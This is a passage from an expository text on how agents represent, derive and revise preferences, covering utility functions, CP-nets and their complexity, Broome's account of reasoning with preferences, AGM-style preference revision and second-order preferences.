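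A goal can also hide the reasons for it. Suppose a client tells his financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. She describes several ways to do it, but he is unhappy with all of them. She asks why he chose 60, and he realises that the number was arbitrary. He wants to leave early because he is restless and worried about his health, but his reasons for keeping his salary and benefits turn out to be much stronger. She also tells him that many early retirees are restless and dissatisfied. He decides to change nothing for at least five years and to try harder to enjoy his job.

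His goal summarised several preferences, about money, health and how he spends his days, together with a belief that retiring would make him less restless. The planner could challenge the belief and ask him to weigh the preferences again. A program with only the instruction "retire at 60" could have found the cheapest way to do it, but it would have had no underlying belief or preferences to question, and it couldn't have worked out whether retiring at 61 would be nearly as good or much worse.

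Goals still have advantages. An agent can check whether an outcome satisfies a goal without comparing that outcome with others. Doyle and colleagues also note that adopting a goal typically involves some commitment to pursuing it, which having a preference does not require.

### Rankings and sums

Nadia could avoid the crudeness of goals by ranking all 1,024 dinners from best to worst. A ranking can capture any complete and transitive preference, and she could compare two dinners by looking up their places. Transitivity means she wouldn't have to consider every pair to build the ranking, but even the most efficient sorting method would take nearly 9,000 comparisons. If she then added an eleventh feature, she would have 2,048 dinners to rank.

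She could give each dinner a number instead, but Brafman and Domshlak point out that most people would find this even harder. Numbers help if there is a short formula for them. An *additive utility function* assigns a number to each value of each feature and adds them up:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ).

The animal that weighed its needs for food and water used a sum of this kind. Nadia needs only ten numbers, one for each feature, showing how much it adds to or takes away from a dinner. To compare two dinners, she adds up the numbers for each dinner's features. To find the best dinner, she includes every feature with a positive number, if all the combinations are possible.

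The sum works only if the features don't interact. A group of features is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the agent ranks the group's values the same way whatever values the other features take. Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer who always prefers a cheap car to an expensive one of the same brand. Among cheap cars he prefers a Toyota to a BMW, but among expensive cars he prefers the BMW. For him, price is preferentially independent of brand, but not vice versa. No additive function fits his ranking, because Toyota would need a higher number than BMW to order the cheap cars correctly and a lower one to order the expensive cars. He could give each combination of brand and price its own number, but each interaction handled this way adds numbers to the list. If all ten of Nadia's features interacted, she would again need 1,024 numbers.

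The numbers are also hard to get. Decision analysts traditionally ask a client about gambles, much as the observer did with Nadia's holidays. In *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, McGeachie (2007) argues that this can take a long time and isn't always necessary. He imagines Mike, who is shopping for a laptop with the help of a program. Mike first says he prefers a 3 GHz machine for $1,500 to a 3.4 GHz machine for $2,000, other things being equal. After seeing more laptops, he adds that weight is more important than price. He then says he would rather pay $1,700 for a 4.5-pound laptop with a 12-inch screen than $1,800 for a 6-pound one with a 14-inch screen. By then the program can rank the remaining laptops in a way that suits him.

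McGeachie's method turns remarks like these into constraints on a utility function. If someone repainting a house says colour is five times as important as price, utility has to rise five times as fast when the colour improves as when the price does. The program then builds a function that meets all the constraints. But many functions may meet them, and the one the program builds will also rank pairs that Mike's remarks didn't settle. Some of the resulting "preferences" may therefore come from how the program chose its numbers, and Mike might reject them if he saw them.

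### Other things being equal

People often state preferences without numbers and without meaning that they hold in every case. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that it would be better than a square table of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) uses his story to introduce preferences *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. Sören Halldén began the philosophical study of such statements in 1957, and Georg Henrik von Wright published a logic of preference in 1963.

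Doyle and colleagues, who developed a similar logic for artificial intelligence, reinterpret goals in this way. An agent desires a balcony, in their relative sense, if it prefers having one to not having one *while everything else stays the same*. If Nadia desires both a balcony and quiet, the flat with both is best and the flat with neither is worst. The noisy flat with a balcony and the quiet flat without one no longer have to be equal, because they differ in both features and each desire only ranks flats that differ in one. Nadia can leave these two flats unranked or add a statement that she prefers a balcony to quiet.

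However, such statements rank few pairs of outcomes. Doyle and colleagues proved that a set of independent desires ranks one outcome above another only if the better outcome fulfils every desire that the worse one fulfils and at least one more, and the two are otherwise the same. Suppose Nadia states one desire for each of ten features that a dinner can have or lack. Her statements rank 3¹⁰ − 2¹⁰ = 58,025 pairs of dinners, about 11 per cent of the total. The other pairs are trade-offs, in which each dinner has a desired feature that the other lacks.

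Another difficulty is that an agent can desire a combination without desiring its parts. Suppose Nadia would most like to buy a lamp and its special bulb. If she can't have both, she would rather buy neither, since either one alone would only take up space. She desires "a lamp and a bulb", but she doesn't desire a lamp other things being equal, because she wouldn't want one without the bulb. Doyle and colleagues note that many planning programs split a combined goal into separate goals, which isn't always valid. A program that did this for Nadia might buy the lamp without the bulb. She needs a way to say that she wants the lamp *if* she gets the bulb.

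### A dinner in three statements

*Conditional preference networks*, or CP-nets, allow conditions of this kind. For each feature, a person names the other features that affect which value she prefers. Boutilier and colleagues call these the feature's *parents*. Then, for each combination of the parents' values, she states which value of the feature she prefers, other things being equal.

Suppose Nadia is choosing a main course and a wine. She prefers meat to fish, and her choice of wine depends on the main course, so the main course is the parent of the wine. She makes three statements, each comparing dinners that differ in one feature.

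| Statement | What it settles directly |
|---|---|
| Meat is better than fish, other things being equal | Meat with red ≻ fish with red, and meat with white ≻ fish with white |
| With meat, red is better than white | Meat with red ≻ meat with white |
| With fish, white is better than red | Fish with white ≻ fish with red |

We can derive the whole order by starting with the worst dinner and improving one feature at a time. With fish and red wine on the table, Nadia can change the wine to white, which is better with fish. She can then change the fish to meat, which is better when the wine stays the same. Finally, she can change the white wine to red, which is better with meat. The order is therefore

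meat with red ≻ meat with white ≻ fish with white ≻ fish with red.

This chain of improvements passes through all four dinners, so every pair is ranked. Nadia may be surprised that she prefers meat with the wrong wine to fish with the right one, because she never said that the main course was more important than the wine. This preference follows from her statement about meat, which also applies when the wine is white. Boutilier and colleagues found the same effect in their examples, where getting a parent feature wrong is always worse than getting one of its children wrong.

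Gaps can appear in the ordering when there are more features. In one of their examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. He wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and he wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These five statements order 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. The exception is meat with vegetable soup and white wine, compared with fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner has the wrong soup for its main course and the wrong wine for its soup, while the fish dinner's only fault is its main course. His statements imply that the main course matters more than the soup and the soup more than the wine, but they don't determine whether one large fault is worse than two smaller ones. He also can't get from either dinner to the other by improvements alone. From the meat dinner, he would have to change meat to fish, which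 is never an improvement. From the fish dinner, he can switch to meat, but every way of then reaching vegetable soup with white wine includes a change for the worse.

Now suppose Nadia doesn't mind whether she eats meat or fish, as long as the wine matches. If she replaces her first statement with "meat and fish are equally good, other things being equal", she contradicts herself:

meat with red ≻ meat with white ∼ fish with white ≻ fish with red ∼ meat with red.

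*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner who prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, and also white wine with fish and fish with white wine. Both matching dinners are then better than both mismatched ones. Neither matching dinner ranks above the other, because changing either the wine or the food first makes the dinner worse. A CP-net can give this order only if it has a cycle of dependence, where the preferred wine depends on the food and the preferred food depends on the wine.

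Cycles can also make statements inconsistent. Suppose Nadia still wants the wine to match the main course, but her husband adds that he prefers fish with red wine and meat with white. By these four statements, fish with red is better than meat with red, fish with white is better than fish with red, meat with white is better than fish with white, and meat with red is better than meat with white. Each statement is sensible on its own, but together they imply that every dinner is better than itself. A CP-net without cycles can't have this inconsistency. Nadia could drop one of the statements, but she would need a reason to drop that one, which is a matter of revising preferences.

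### Short descriptions and hard comparisons

A CP-net can be short. If ten yes-or-no features have at most two parents each, each feature needs at most four statements, so 40 are enough. If the net has no cycles, 35 are enough, because at least one feature must have no parents and another can have at most one. When Nadia's taste in wine changes, she can replace a statement about wine without changing the others. But each extra parent doubles the number of statements a feature needs, so a feature that depended on all nine others would need 512.

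The best outcome is also easy to find when there are no cycles. Nadia sets the features that have no parents to their better values, then sets the features that depend on those, and continues until she has set all ten. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that displays medical records this way. A physician states how to show each of six parts of a record, such as a CT scan, an X-ray and some notes, depending on how the program shows the others. If a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the program keeps that choice and works out the best way to show the rest of the record.

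Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder, because it requires a search for a chain of improvements. Even in the small net, the order of the changes matters. To show that meat with white wine is better than fish with red, Nadia has to change the wine first. If she changes the fish to meat first, she reaches the best dinner, which she can't improve. With many features there are many such dead ends, and the shortest chain may have to change the same feature back and forth.

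The difficulty depends on how the features are connected. The results below are for yes-or-no features.

| Connections between features | Time needed to compare two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Each feature has at most one parent, and there are no cycles | Grows at most with the square of the number of features |
| Several parents allowed, but no loops even if the direction of dependence is ignored | Polynomial, if the number of parents has a fixed limit |
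| No cycles, and at most one path of dependence from any feature to another | NP-complete |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

No known method solves every NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Goldsmith and colleagues proved the PSPACE-completeness result for nets with cycles by showing that a comparison can be as hard as a general planning problem, in which a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from one state to another. They also showed that checking whether such a net is consistent is just as hard. For the simplest nets, *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) reports a faster method that takes time proportional to the number of features. According to *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018), the exact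 difficulty for yes-or-no nets that have no cycles but many paths between features was still an open question.

These results describe the worst cases as nets get larger. They hardly matter for Nadia's dinner, since a computer can search all 1,024 outcomes almost instantly. With 60 yes-or-no features, there would be more than 10¹⁸ outcomes, too many for a program to rely on checking them all.

No language can describe every preference briefly, because there are far more possible rankings than short descriptions. For example, ten binary features define 1,024 possible dinners, which can be ranked without ties in roughly 10²⁶⁴⁰ ways. There are fewer than 10²⁸ different CP-nets in which each of those features has at most two parents, so these CP-nets can describe almost none of the rankings exactly. CP-nets and additive functions are useful only because people's preferences tend to have structure,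 with most features depending on few others.

Most of these languages describe whatever structure the agent's preferences happen to have. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) instead proposes a condition on which preferences *should* be independent, given what the agent knows about causes. In a CP-net, preferences over a feature are independent of other features given its parents, whereas under this condition they are independent given its effects. Roughly, if coffee matters to Nadia only because of its taste and what it does to her sleep, once those are fixed, it shouldn't matter to her whether the drink is coffee.

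A more expressive language lets an agent state more preferences, but makes comparisons harder. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) studies a language whose statements can change several features at once. In its example, a traveller prefers city 3 to city 1, and prefers flying to driving if she leaves now. In a CP-net she couldn't say whether she would rather fly to city 1 or drive to city 3, but here she can add that she would rather fly to city 1. She can also say that leaving now is better whatever the city and the means of transport. This language can express any transitive preference, complete or not, if necessary by listing the comparisons one at a time. But many questions about sets of such statements are PSPACE-hard.

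An agent can also make comparisons easy by giving up trade-offs. In a lexicographic ranking, it compares two outcomes on the most important feature first and considers the next feature only if they are equal on that one. With ten features, this takes at most ten comparisons. In its simplest form, though, the ranking lets even a tiny difference on the most important feature outweigh any difference on the others, as with the animal that always put safety first.

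Sometimes an agent can use one language to state its preferences and another to compute with them. Fargier and Mengin discuss translating a set of preference statements in advance into a form that allows quick answers, even if that form is much larger. A shopping website, for example, could translate the preferences overnight and then compare products quickly while a customer waits. This helps only if the agent will use the same preferences to answer enough questions to justify the translation.

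### When to leave gaps

Nadia may not need to fill the gaps in her stated preferences. If she can have any dinner she likes, a CP-net without cycles already determines the best one, so it doesn't matter how two worse dinners compare. Mike didn't need a complete ranking of laptops either. He answered questions as they came up, and stopped when he had found a laptop he might buy.

An agent may also only need to answer an easier question than which of two outcomes is better. For example, a shop that lists products for a customer only has to avoid putting a product above one she prefers. Boutilier and colleagues give a quick method for finding an acceptable order for any two outcomes in a CP-net without cycles, and show how to use it to sort a whole list. If the customer's statements don't determine which of two products she prefers, either order is acceptable, so the shop shouldn't treat a product's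 position on the list as evidence of what she prefers.

Asking Nadia about a pair of options she hasn't ranked can also create a preference, so she should record why she left the pair unranked. Asking might help if nobody has asked her about the pair before, but it would probably be pointless if she has thought about it and couldn't decide.

Gaps in an agent's preferences are a bigger problem when it has to choose between outcomes it hasn't compared. Like the pizza committee, it can keep what it has, but only if it already has one of the options. Gaps are also a problem when nobody will be available to answer further questions. Brafman and Domshlak give the example of autonomous agents on Mars, whose designers have to give them their objectives in advance. The designers have to state enough preferences for the choices they expect the agent to face and give it a rule for the choices they didn't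 foresee.

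## Deriving and revising preferences

When Nadia stated her preferences about dinner, she didn't realize they implied that she would rather have meat with the wrong wine than fish with the right one. Until she works this out, it may not affect what she orders. If she works it out and dislikes it, she will have to give up one of the statements that led to it. So an agent that states its preferences must sometimes derive new ones and sometimes drop old ones. What must it represent to do either?

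The simplest derivation has two premises. Omar would rather cycle to work than walk, and would rather walk than drive. He has never compared cycling with driving.

### Reasoning about one's own preferences

The philosopher John Broome's 2006 chapter *Reasoning with Preferences?* examines steps of this kind. He starts from requirements of rationality, such as the requirement to believe q if one believes both p and that if p then q. Each requirement rules out some disorderly combination of attitudes, and transitivity can count as such a requirement on preferences. Broome asks whether people can bring themselves to meet these requirements by reasoning.

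On one model, Omar reasons *about* his attitudes. He believes that he prefers cycling to walking and walking to driving. He also believes that rationality requires anyone with those two preferences to prefer cycling to driving, so he concludes that he ought to prefer cycling to driving.

This conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since Omar could also meet the requirement by ceasing to prefer walking to driving. Even if it did follow, he would still need a way to get from believing he ought to have the preference to having it. He might try to acquire the preference by intending to have it. This hardly ever works with beliefs. Nobody comes to believe that a café is open by intending to believe it, which is why Broome rejects the model for beliefs. Preferences may be easier to change. If Omar intends to prefer cycling, he can cycle every day until he does, but then he has acquired the preference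 by training, and his reasoning only gave him a motive to train.

The model also demands a lot of self-knowledge. As Dietrich and colleagues report, Broome thinks a child can infer one thing from two others without having the concept of a belief. Adults, too, can be wrong about their attitudes. In Broome's *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, a person who always shops on Fridays learns in July that the shops will close on the last Friday in August, and decides to go that Thursday instead. By early August she has forgotten the change and would say she is going on Friday. When the week comes, she remembers and goes on Thursday. She had the intention throughout, although for a while she didn't believe she had it.

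Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, add that people can discover attitudes, their own or other people's, by reasoning about them. If Nadia knows Omar's two preferences and assumes that he is consistent, she can infer that he would rather cycle than drive. She doesn't acquire his preference by inferring it. Omar could make the same inference about himself and be wrong if he hasn't formed the preference.

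### Reasoning with the preferences themselves

Broome proposes instead that people reason with the *contents* of their attitudes, meaning what they believe, intend or prefer. The rules they follow must also take account of the type of attitude. Someone who intends to go to a conference, and learns that she can't go without registering, may conclude by intending to register. If she merely expects to be there, she may conclude only that somebody will have registered her. Broome therefore describes reasoning as an operation on *marked contents*, which are pairs of a content and a type of attitude.

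People often express the mark in words. English marks preferences with "rather", an observation that, according to Dietrich and Staras, Broome credits to Jonathan Dancy. Omar can say to himself, "Rather cycle than walk, rather walk than drive, so rather cycle than drive." He mentions cycling, walking and driving, but not himself or his preferences. Without a mark like this, one might suspect that people who seem to reason with preferences are only reasoning with beliefs about which things are better.

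So Broome's account allows reasoning with preferences, but he is cautious about calling Omar's step correct. McHugh and Way (2015) note in *Broome on Reasoning* that in his 2013 book Broome officially endorses three forms of reasoning, all of which end in a belief or an intention. He describes the transitivity step only as plausibly correct. Since a preference may be neither true nor false, Broome looks for a standard of correctness in the requirements of rationality.

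McHugh and Way doubt that these requirements can supply one, because bad reasoning can satisfy them too. Suppose someone believes that she ought to visit her aunt but doesn't intend to. She reasons that she isn't going to visit, so it must be all right not to, and gives up the belief. Her attitudes now fit together, but she has reasoned badly. McHugh and Way propose instead that correct reasoning leads from correct attitudes to further correct ones, other things being equal. If it is correct to prefer cycling to walking exactly when cycling is better, and if "better than" is transitive, Omar's step counts as correct reasoning. This defence doesn't require preferences to be beliefs about the good, so Lewis's theorem doesn't threaten it. It does require facts about what is better, and anyone who doubts there are such facts will need something like the money pump instead.

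McHugh and Way also require the reasoner to be in a position to see that the conclusion follows. Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, may well follow from the axioms of arithmetic, but nobody can yet infer it from them correctly. Large sets of conditional preference statements can pose the same problem. One dinner may rank above another through a chain of hundreds of small improvements, and a diner who concluded this without working through the chain would be guessing.

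If Broome is right about how the step works, Omar needs both premises as separate items, marked as preferences, that one process can read together. That comes close to the definition of an explicit preference. He doesn't need to believe that he has these preferences, or to represent the rule. Broome compares following a rule of reasoning to following a rule of grammar, which most speakers can't state, and Dennett's calculator conforms to arithmetic in a similar way.

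However, Omar needs this step only because he stores comparisons. If he stored a value for each way of getting to work, he could compare the values directly.

### What reasoning can and cannot put right

Dietrich and colleagues turned Broome's account into a formal model to find out which requirements people can meet by reasoning. An agent's *constitution*, C, is the set of all its attitudes. Omar's contains (cycle, walk, ≻) and (walk, drive, ≻). The model treats strict preference and indifference as two separate attitudes, since weak preference seems to be a mathematical convenience and not something a person feels. A *reasoning rule* is a pair (P, c), where P is a set of premise attitudes and c is a conclusion. The rule adds c to C if C contains everything in P, and otherwise does nothing. The agent applies its rules until they add nothing new.

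Following Broome, the model allows a rule of conscious reasoning to add attitudes, but not to remove them or to use the absence of an attitude as a premise. Whether reasoning can ensure that a requirement is met therefore depends on the requirement's form.

| Form of requirement | Example | Can reasoning secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closure: if the agent has certain attitudes, it has a certain further one | Prefer cycling to driving, given the other two preferences | Yes |
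| Consistency: the agent doesn't have certain attitudes together | Don't prefer cycling to walking and also walking to cycling | No |
| Completeness: the agent has at least one of certain attitudes | Prefer cycling to driving, or driving to cycling, or be indifferent | Only with rules that make some consistent agents inconsistent |

An agent can secure closure by having one rule for each closure requirement. These rules never make a consistent agent inconsistent, because a consistent set of attitudes is, by definition, part of some fully rational set, which already contains every conclusion the rules could add. An agent can also manage with fewer rules if it takes more steps. If Omar ranked ten ways of getting to work by making nine comparisons between adjacent options, he could apply the transitivity rule eight times to derive a preference for the best over the worst. A rule made for that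 one conclusion would let him derive it in one step, but he would have to store it along with many others.

Consistency fails because adding attitudes can't remove a conflict and can make it worse. Suppose Carla, whose choices of drinks formed a circle, prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If she reasons from these preferences by transitivity, she will come to prefer tea to water, coffee to tea and water to coffee. She will then come to prefer each drink to itself, which brings her from three preferences to all nine that are possible among three drinks.

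An agent can complete its preferences with a rule that has no premises, such as "come to prefer cycling to driving". This rule works for Omar. But someone who prefers driving to walking and walking to cycling, and has no preference yet between driving and cycling, would end up with circular preferences by following it. To avoid this, the agent would have to form the preference only if it lacked certain others, and in the model, it can't reason from the absence of a preference. Dietrich and colleagues therefore wonder whether rationality requires complete preferences. If it doesn't, people whose choices vary with the setting may simply have no preference, and economists who accuse them of errors in reasoning may be wrong.

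Ties cause a related difficulty. Dietrich and Staras, adapting a case of Broome's, consider a traveller who intends to visit Venice and thinks the boat and the train are equally good ways to get there. Her premises equally support intending to take the boat and intending to take the train, and nothing in Broome's account prevents her from forming both intentions. In one solution Dietrich and Staras consider, she reasons only as far as the intention to take one or the other, and some automatic process later picks the boat.

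Automatic processes may also explain how people get rid of conflicting attitudes. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning can help indirectly. Carla might conclude through reasoning that she has no grounds for preferring water to tea, and the preference may then fade. Or she might keep forming attitudes that conflict with it until it fails to renew itself. They also mention a suggestion from psychology that an explicit attitude can sometimes displace an implicit one. If Carla reaches for water out of habit, a consciously formed preference for tea might displace the habit. In all these cases, she depends at some point on a process she doesn't control.

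The result about consistency follows almost immediately from the rule that reasoning can't remove an attitude, and the result about completeness follows from the rule that reasoning can't start from the absence of one. Dietrich and colleagues say that anyone who rejects both rules avoids the difficulty. Carla can cross out a line in her notebook, and a programmer can write a rule that deletes an entry. Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on how we define the word, but Carla still has to decide which line to cross out.

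### A new preference that doesn't fit

Suppose Omar has derived his preference for cycling over driving, so that his order is

cycle ≻ walk ≻ drive.

Then something persuades him to prefer driving to cycling. Haret and Wallner (2021) study this case in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, using items numbered 1, 2 and 3. An agent ranks 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, then accepts 3 over 1. They assume that the new preference comes from an authoritative source, so the agent must accept it, and that the agent should give up no more of its old order than necessary.

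Omar can't just add the new preference, because his preferences would then be circular. Deleting the preference it directly contradicts, cycling over driving, isn't enough either. He derived that preference from two others, and if he keeps both he can derive it again. To get rid of an implied preference, he has to give up at least one of the preferences that imply it.

| What Omar keeps | His new order |
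|---|---|
| Cycling over walking | drive ≻ cycle ≻ walk |
| Walking over driving | walk ≻ drive ≻ cycle |
| Neither | drive ≻ cycle, with walking unranked |

Omar can't use his old order to decide which premise to keep, because each is a single step in it and dropping either would restore consistency. Haret and Wallner therefore also give the agent a ranking of the comparisons themselves. If Omar cares more about keeping his preference for cycling over walking, driving goes to the top. If he cares more about keeping his preference for walking over driving, cycling goes to the bottom. If he cares equally about both, he drops both.

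With more options, the method works in stages. Suppose Omar also ranks the bus below driving. The new preference creates no conflict about the bus, so he starts with driving over cycling and leaves the bus below everything else. He then takes his remaining comparisons in order of importance and adds each one unless it would complete a circle. If cycling over walking matters most, he adds it first. He can't then add walking over driving, and he ends with

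drive ≻ cycle ≻ walk ≻ bus.

When several comparisons are equally important, he adds either all of them or none, so ties can leave gaps in the resulting order. His method starts from an order without gaps, so it isn't clear that he could apply it again. Haret and Wallner avoid this problem by ruling out ties between comparisons.

The conflict depends on the preferences being strict. Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues (2023), in *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory*, model agents who update their preferences after hearing from their neighbours in a network. These agents store weak preferences, so they can combine any two orders by pooling the comparisons and adding whatever follows by transitivity. If Omar stored only "at least as good as" comparisons, he could add the new one to the old ones and end up indifferent between cycling, walking and driving. His preferences would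 be consistent, but they would no longer give him any reason to choose one option over another. This indifference would still be different from not having compared the options yet.

### Rules for revising well

Haret and Wallner propose four postulates for revising preferences coherently, without saying which comparisons an agent ought to care about most. One requires the revised order to be free of circles and to consist of the new preference, some of the comparisons that the agent had directly stated, and whatever follows from these. This rules out a fourth result for Omar, in which he prefers driving to both cycling and walking but no longer ranks cycling against walking. He could derive driving over walking only by using cycling over walking, which he has dropped.

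Another postulate requires the agent to keep every preference that the conflict doesn't affect, such as Omar's low opinion of the bus. The remaining two require different revisions to be consistent with each other. Roughly, if an agent accepts two new preferences together, it should reach the same order as if it had revised by one and then simply added the other, provided that adding it causes no conflict. So if Omar once gives up other comparisons to keep his preference for cycling over walking, he shouldn't give up that preference to keep one of those comparisons the next time they conflict.

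These last two postulates don't always make sense. Suppose Omar prefers cycling to walking, walking to driving, and driving to the bus, and cares about these preferences in that order, from most to least. If he has to accept a preference for the bus over cycling, he keeps the first two and drops the third. If he also has to accept a preference for driving over cycling, he can no longer keep both of the first two. He drops walking over driving, and can then keep driving over the bus, even though it is no more important to him than before. Haret and Wallner apply the two postulates only where the new preferences don't interfere with each other in this way.

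With that restriction, they prove that an agent satisfies all four postulates exactly when it revises as though it ranked its directly stated comparisons. An observer can work out the ranking from how the agent revises. To learn whether Omar cares more about preferring cycling to walking or about preferring driving to the bus, the observer can get him to accept that he prefers walking to driving and the bus to cycling. Omar then can't keep both of his original comparisons, and the observer sees which one he drops.

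This theorem, like those that represent an agent as having a utility function, shows only that the agent behaves *as if* it had a ranking of its comparisons, not that it stores one. In one of Haret and Wallner's examples, the method always protects the comparisons nearest the top of the order. An agent could follow this method with a single instruction and no stored ranking of comparisons. It does need to represent its first-order comparisons explicitly, because it has to identify the ones it stated directly, check whether they form a circle and remove them one at a time.

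### Comparing preferences with beliefs

The "AGM" in Haret and Wallner's title stands for Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published a theory of belief revision in 1985. Suppose Nadia believes that the café is open whenever its lights are on, and that its lights are on, but then finds the door locked. She has to accept that the café is closed, but logic alone doesn't determine which of her two beliefs to give up. The theory requires her to accept the new belief, remain consistent, keep her old beliefs if there is no conflict, and make choices that are stable from one revision to the next. Haret and Wallner matched their postulates to these requirements. Theories of this kind often determine what to give up by ranking possible situations by plausibility.

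Preferences are harder to revise than beliefs in one respect, because they have to be transitive. An agent that keeps one comparison may be forced to accept others that it never selected, so two new preferences can interfere with each other. Haret and Wallner say ordinary belief revision doesn't have this problem.

Nadia can also look through the window to see whether the lights are on, whereas Omar has nothing similar to check when deciding whether to keep cycling over walking or walking over driving. But he can ask why he now prefers driving to cycling. If his doctor told him that cycling was damaging his shoulder, he has a reason to think less of cycling but not to think better of driving. He should then keep walking over driving, which puts cycling last. If his firm has started sending him home with heavy equipment, driving has become more attractive and should probably go first. The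 right revision therefore depends on where the new preference comes from, which Haret and Wallner deliberately set aside.

An agent that recorded its reasons, as in Dietrich and List's theory, would often not need a separate ranking of comparisons. It could change what it believes about its options, or which of their properties matter to it, and work out their order again. The ranking seems most useful to an agent that has kept its comparisons but lost the reasons for them, or never had any. The earlier example of Nadia and her husband, whose four statements about food and wine led in a circle, may be such a case. If each simply has a taste for certain combinations, they have no reasons to look up and must decide which statement they mind losing least.

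### Preferences about preferences

Haret and Wallner connect their ranking of comparisons with an older discussion of *second-order preferences*, or preferences about which preferences to have. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt thought that being a person requires the ability to care which of one's desires leads to action, and he called an agent that doesn't care a *wanton*.

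Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a logical form in *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). Philosophers commonly represent the objects of a preference as sentences or propositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. "He prefers smoking to abstaining" is itself a sentence, so it can be the object of a further preference. A reluctant smoker can then prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference. Economists who treat the objects of preference as bundles of goods can't express this as easily, because preferences aren't goods.

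The economist Amartya Sen proposed ranking whole rankings. A person can compare the order she actually has with the order she would have if she were less selfish, and judge which is more moral. This can express more than Jeffrey's comparisons of single preferences, but a ranking of rankings is much too long to store as a list. With ten options, Sen's agent would have to rank 3,628,800 possible orders, even without ties, while Haret and Wallner's agent has to rank only the nine comparisons between neighbouring options in its own order. Sen's agent would need a shorter principle, such as favouring rankings that put other people's health above one's own convenience.

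The role of second-order preferences is less clear. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that they bear only on actions that change or maintain first-order preferences, rather than overruling those preferences. On this account, a reluctant smoker's preference not to want cigarettes gives him a reason to buy nicotine patches, but it doesn't directly count against the cigarette in front of him. In practice, refusing a cigarette is hard to separate from changing the preference, because each refusal may also weaken the habit. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire.

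Another puzzle is whether a consistent agent can disapprove of its own preferences. Suppose the smoker ranks smoking above abstaining and knows that he will do whatever he prefers. If he came to prefer abstaining, he would abstain, which he now ranks lower, so it seems he should want to keep his current preference. This doesn't follow if he also cares about something besides smoking, such as no longer being the kind of person who craves it. Or "prefer" may have two meanings here, one for his craving for the cigarette and another for his overall evaluation, which favours abstaining. On that reading, the conflict is between an evaluation and a habit rather than between a higher-order preference and a lower-order one.

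*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* makes a similar distinction for economics, between conflict among several preferences, which belong to a person's different roles or goals, and change in a single preference over time. In either case, the person may or may not identify with the preference. A parent who works late may be torn between two preferences that she accepts as her own. Someone who has slowly grown to like gambling may have only one preference about it and wish it hadn't changed.

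### Revising and retraining

Second-order preferences seem to offer an argument for explicit representation, because an agent can't want to get rid of a preference without representing it. A smoker who wishes he didn't like cigarettes has a preference about that liking, so he must represent it. An agent with only dispositions could like cigarettes but couldn't have this second-order preference.

This shows that the smoker has to represent *the fact that* he prefers smoking, but not that the preference itself is explicit. His liking for cigarettes may consist entirely of habit and nicotine dependence. He can discover it by noticing how often he lights up, just as Carla could learn about her preferences by remembering what she drank. His belief about the habit is explicit, while the habit remains an implicit preference. The argument therefore supports only the need for a record of one's preferences,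 like the one the household robot keeps of its owner's.

If an explicit comparison guided the smoker's smoking, he might change his behavior by reconsidering that comparison. Since he smokes out of habit, he has to use patches, avoid the bar where he smokes and reward himself for each day without a cigarette. If this works, he will end up with a different preference. Animals often change their preferences through experience, as rats do when a food has made them ill. So an agent can revise its preferences, in the sense of coming to have different ones, even if it has never represented any of them explicitly.

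Retraining can cause its own problems, which depend on what the training changes. Suppose Omar's preferences were only habits, one for each pair of options, and somebody trained him to drive when he could have cycled. He would still cycle rather than walk, and walk rather than drive. His choices would then be circular and, like the robot with a scrambled search order, he would depend on somebody else to notice.

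An agent that instead stores values, such as 3 for cycling, 2 for walking and 1 for driving, can't have circular preferences, however those values change. If training raises driving to 4, the order becomes drive ≻ cycle ≻ walk. If it lowers cycling to 0, the order becomes walk ≻ drive ≻ cycle. These are the same two orders that Omar could reach by giving up one of his premises. The agent still has to settle which comparison to keep, but it now does so by changing a number, and an experience that concerns only cycling will tend to change the right one. The agent can't reach the third result, in which it prefers driving to cycling and leaves walking unranked until it has thought again. To do so, it would need a way to withdraw a comparison without replacing it.

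An agent can make its preferences consistent again without explicit comparisons if it derives them from its values or a trainer corrects them. With explicit comparisons, it can revise a preference after learning a single new fact, identify other preferences that depended on it, and suspend judgement about those. Retraining may need many repetitions and can alter responses that nobody meant to change.

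Someone who retrains himself needs to represent the preference he wants to change. The smoker couldn't have chosen his patches without knowing what he wanted to stop wanting. But when someone else does the retraining, the representation can be theirs alone. A dog whose owner has trained it to walk past discarded food has a new preference, and only the owner needed to represent the old one or the new one.

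## Explaining a choice by citing a preference

A dog that has learned to walk past discarded food can't say why it does so, though its owner can. People can explain their own choices, and they often do so by citing a preference. When her host asks Nadia why she took tea, she says she prefers it to coffee. He may want to know what to offer her next time, what made her take the tea, or whether she had a good reason for taking it. Her answer could settle one of these questions but not the others.

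### Predicting, causing and justifying

The host needs only a ranking that fits Nadia's past choices to predict her next drink. The household robot's choices are just as predictable, although nothing inside it compares drinks.

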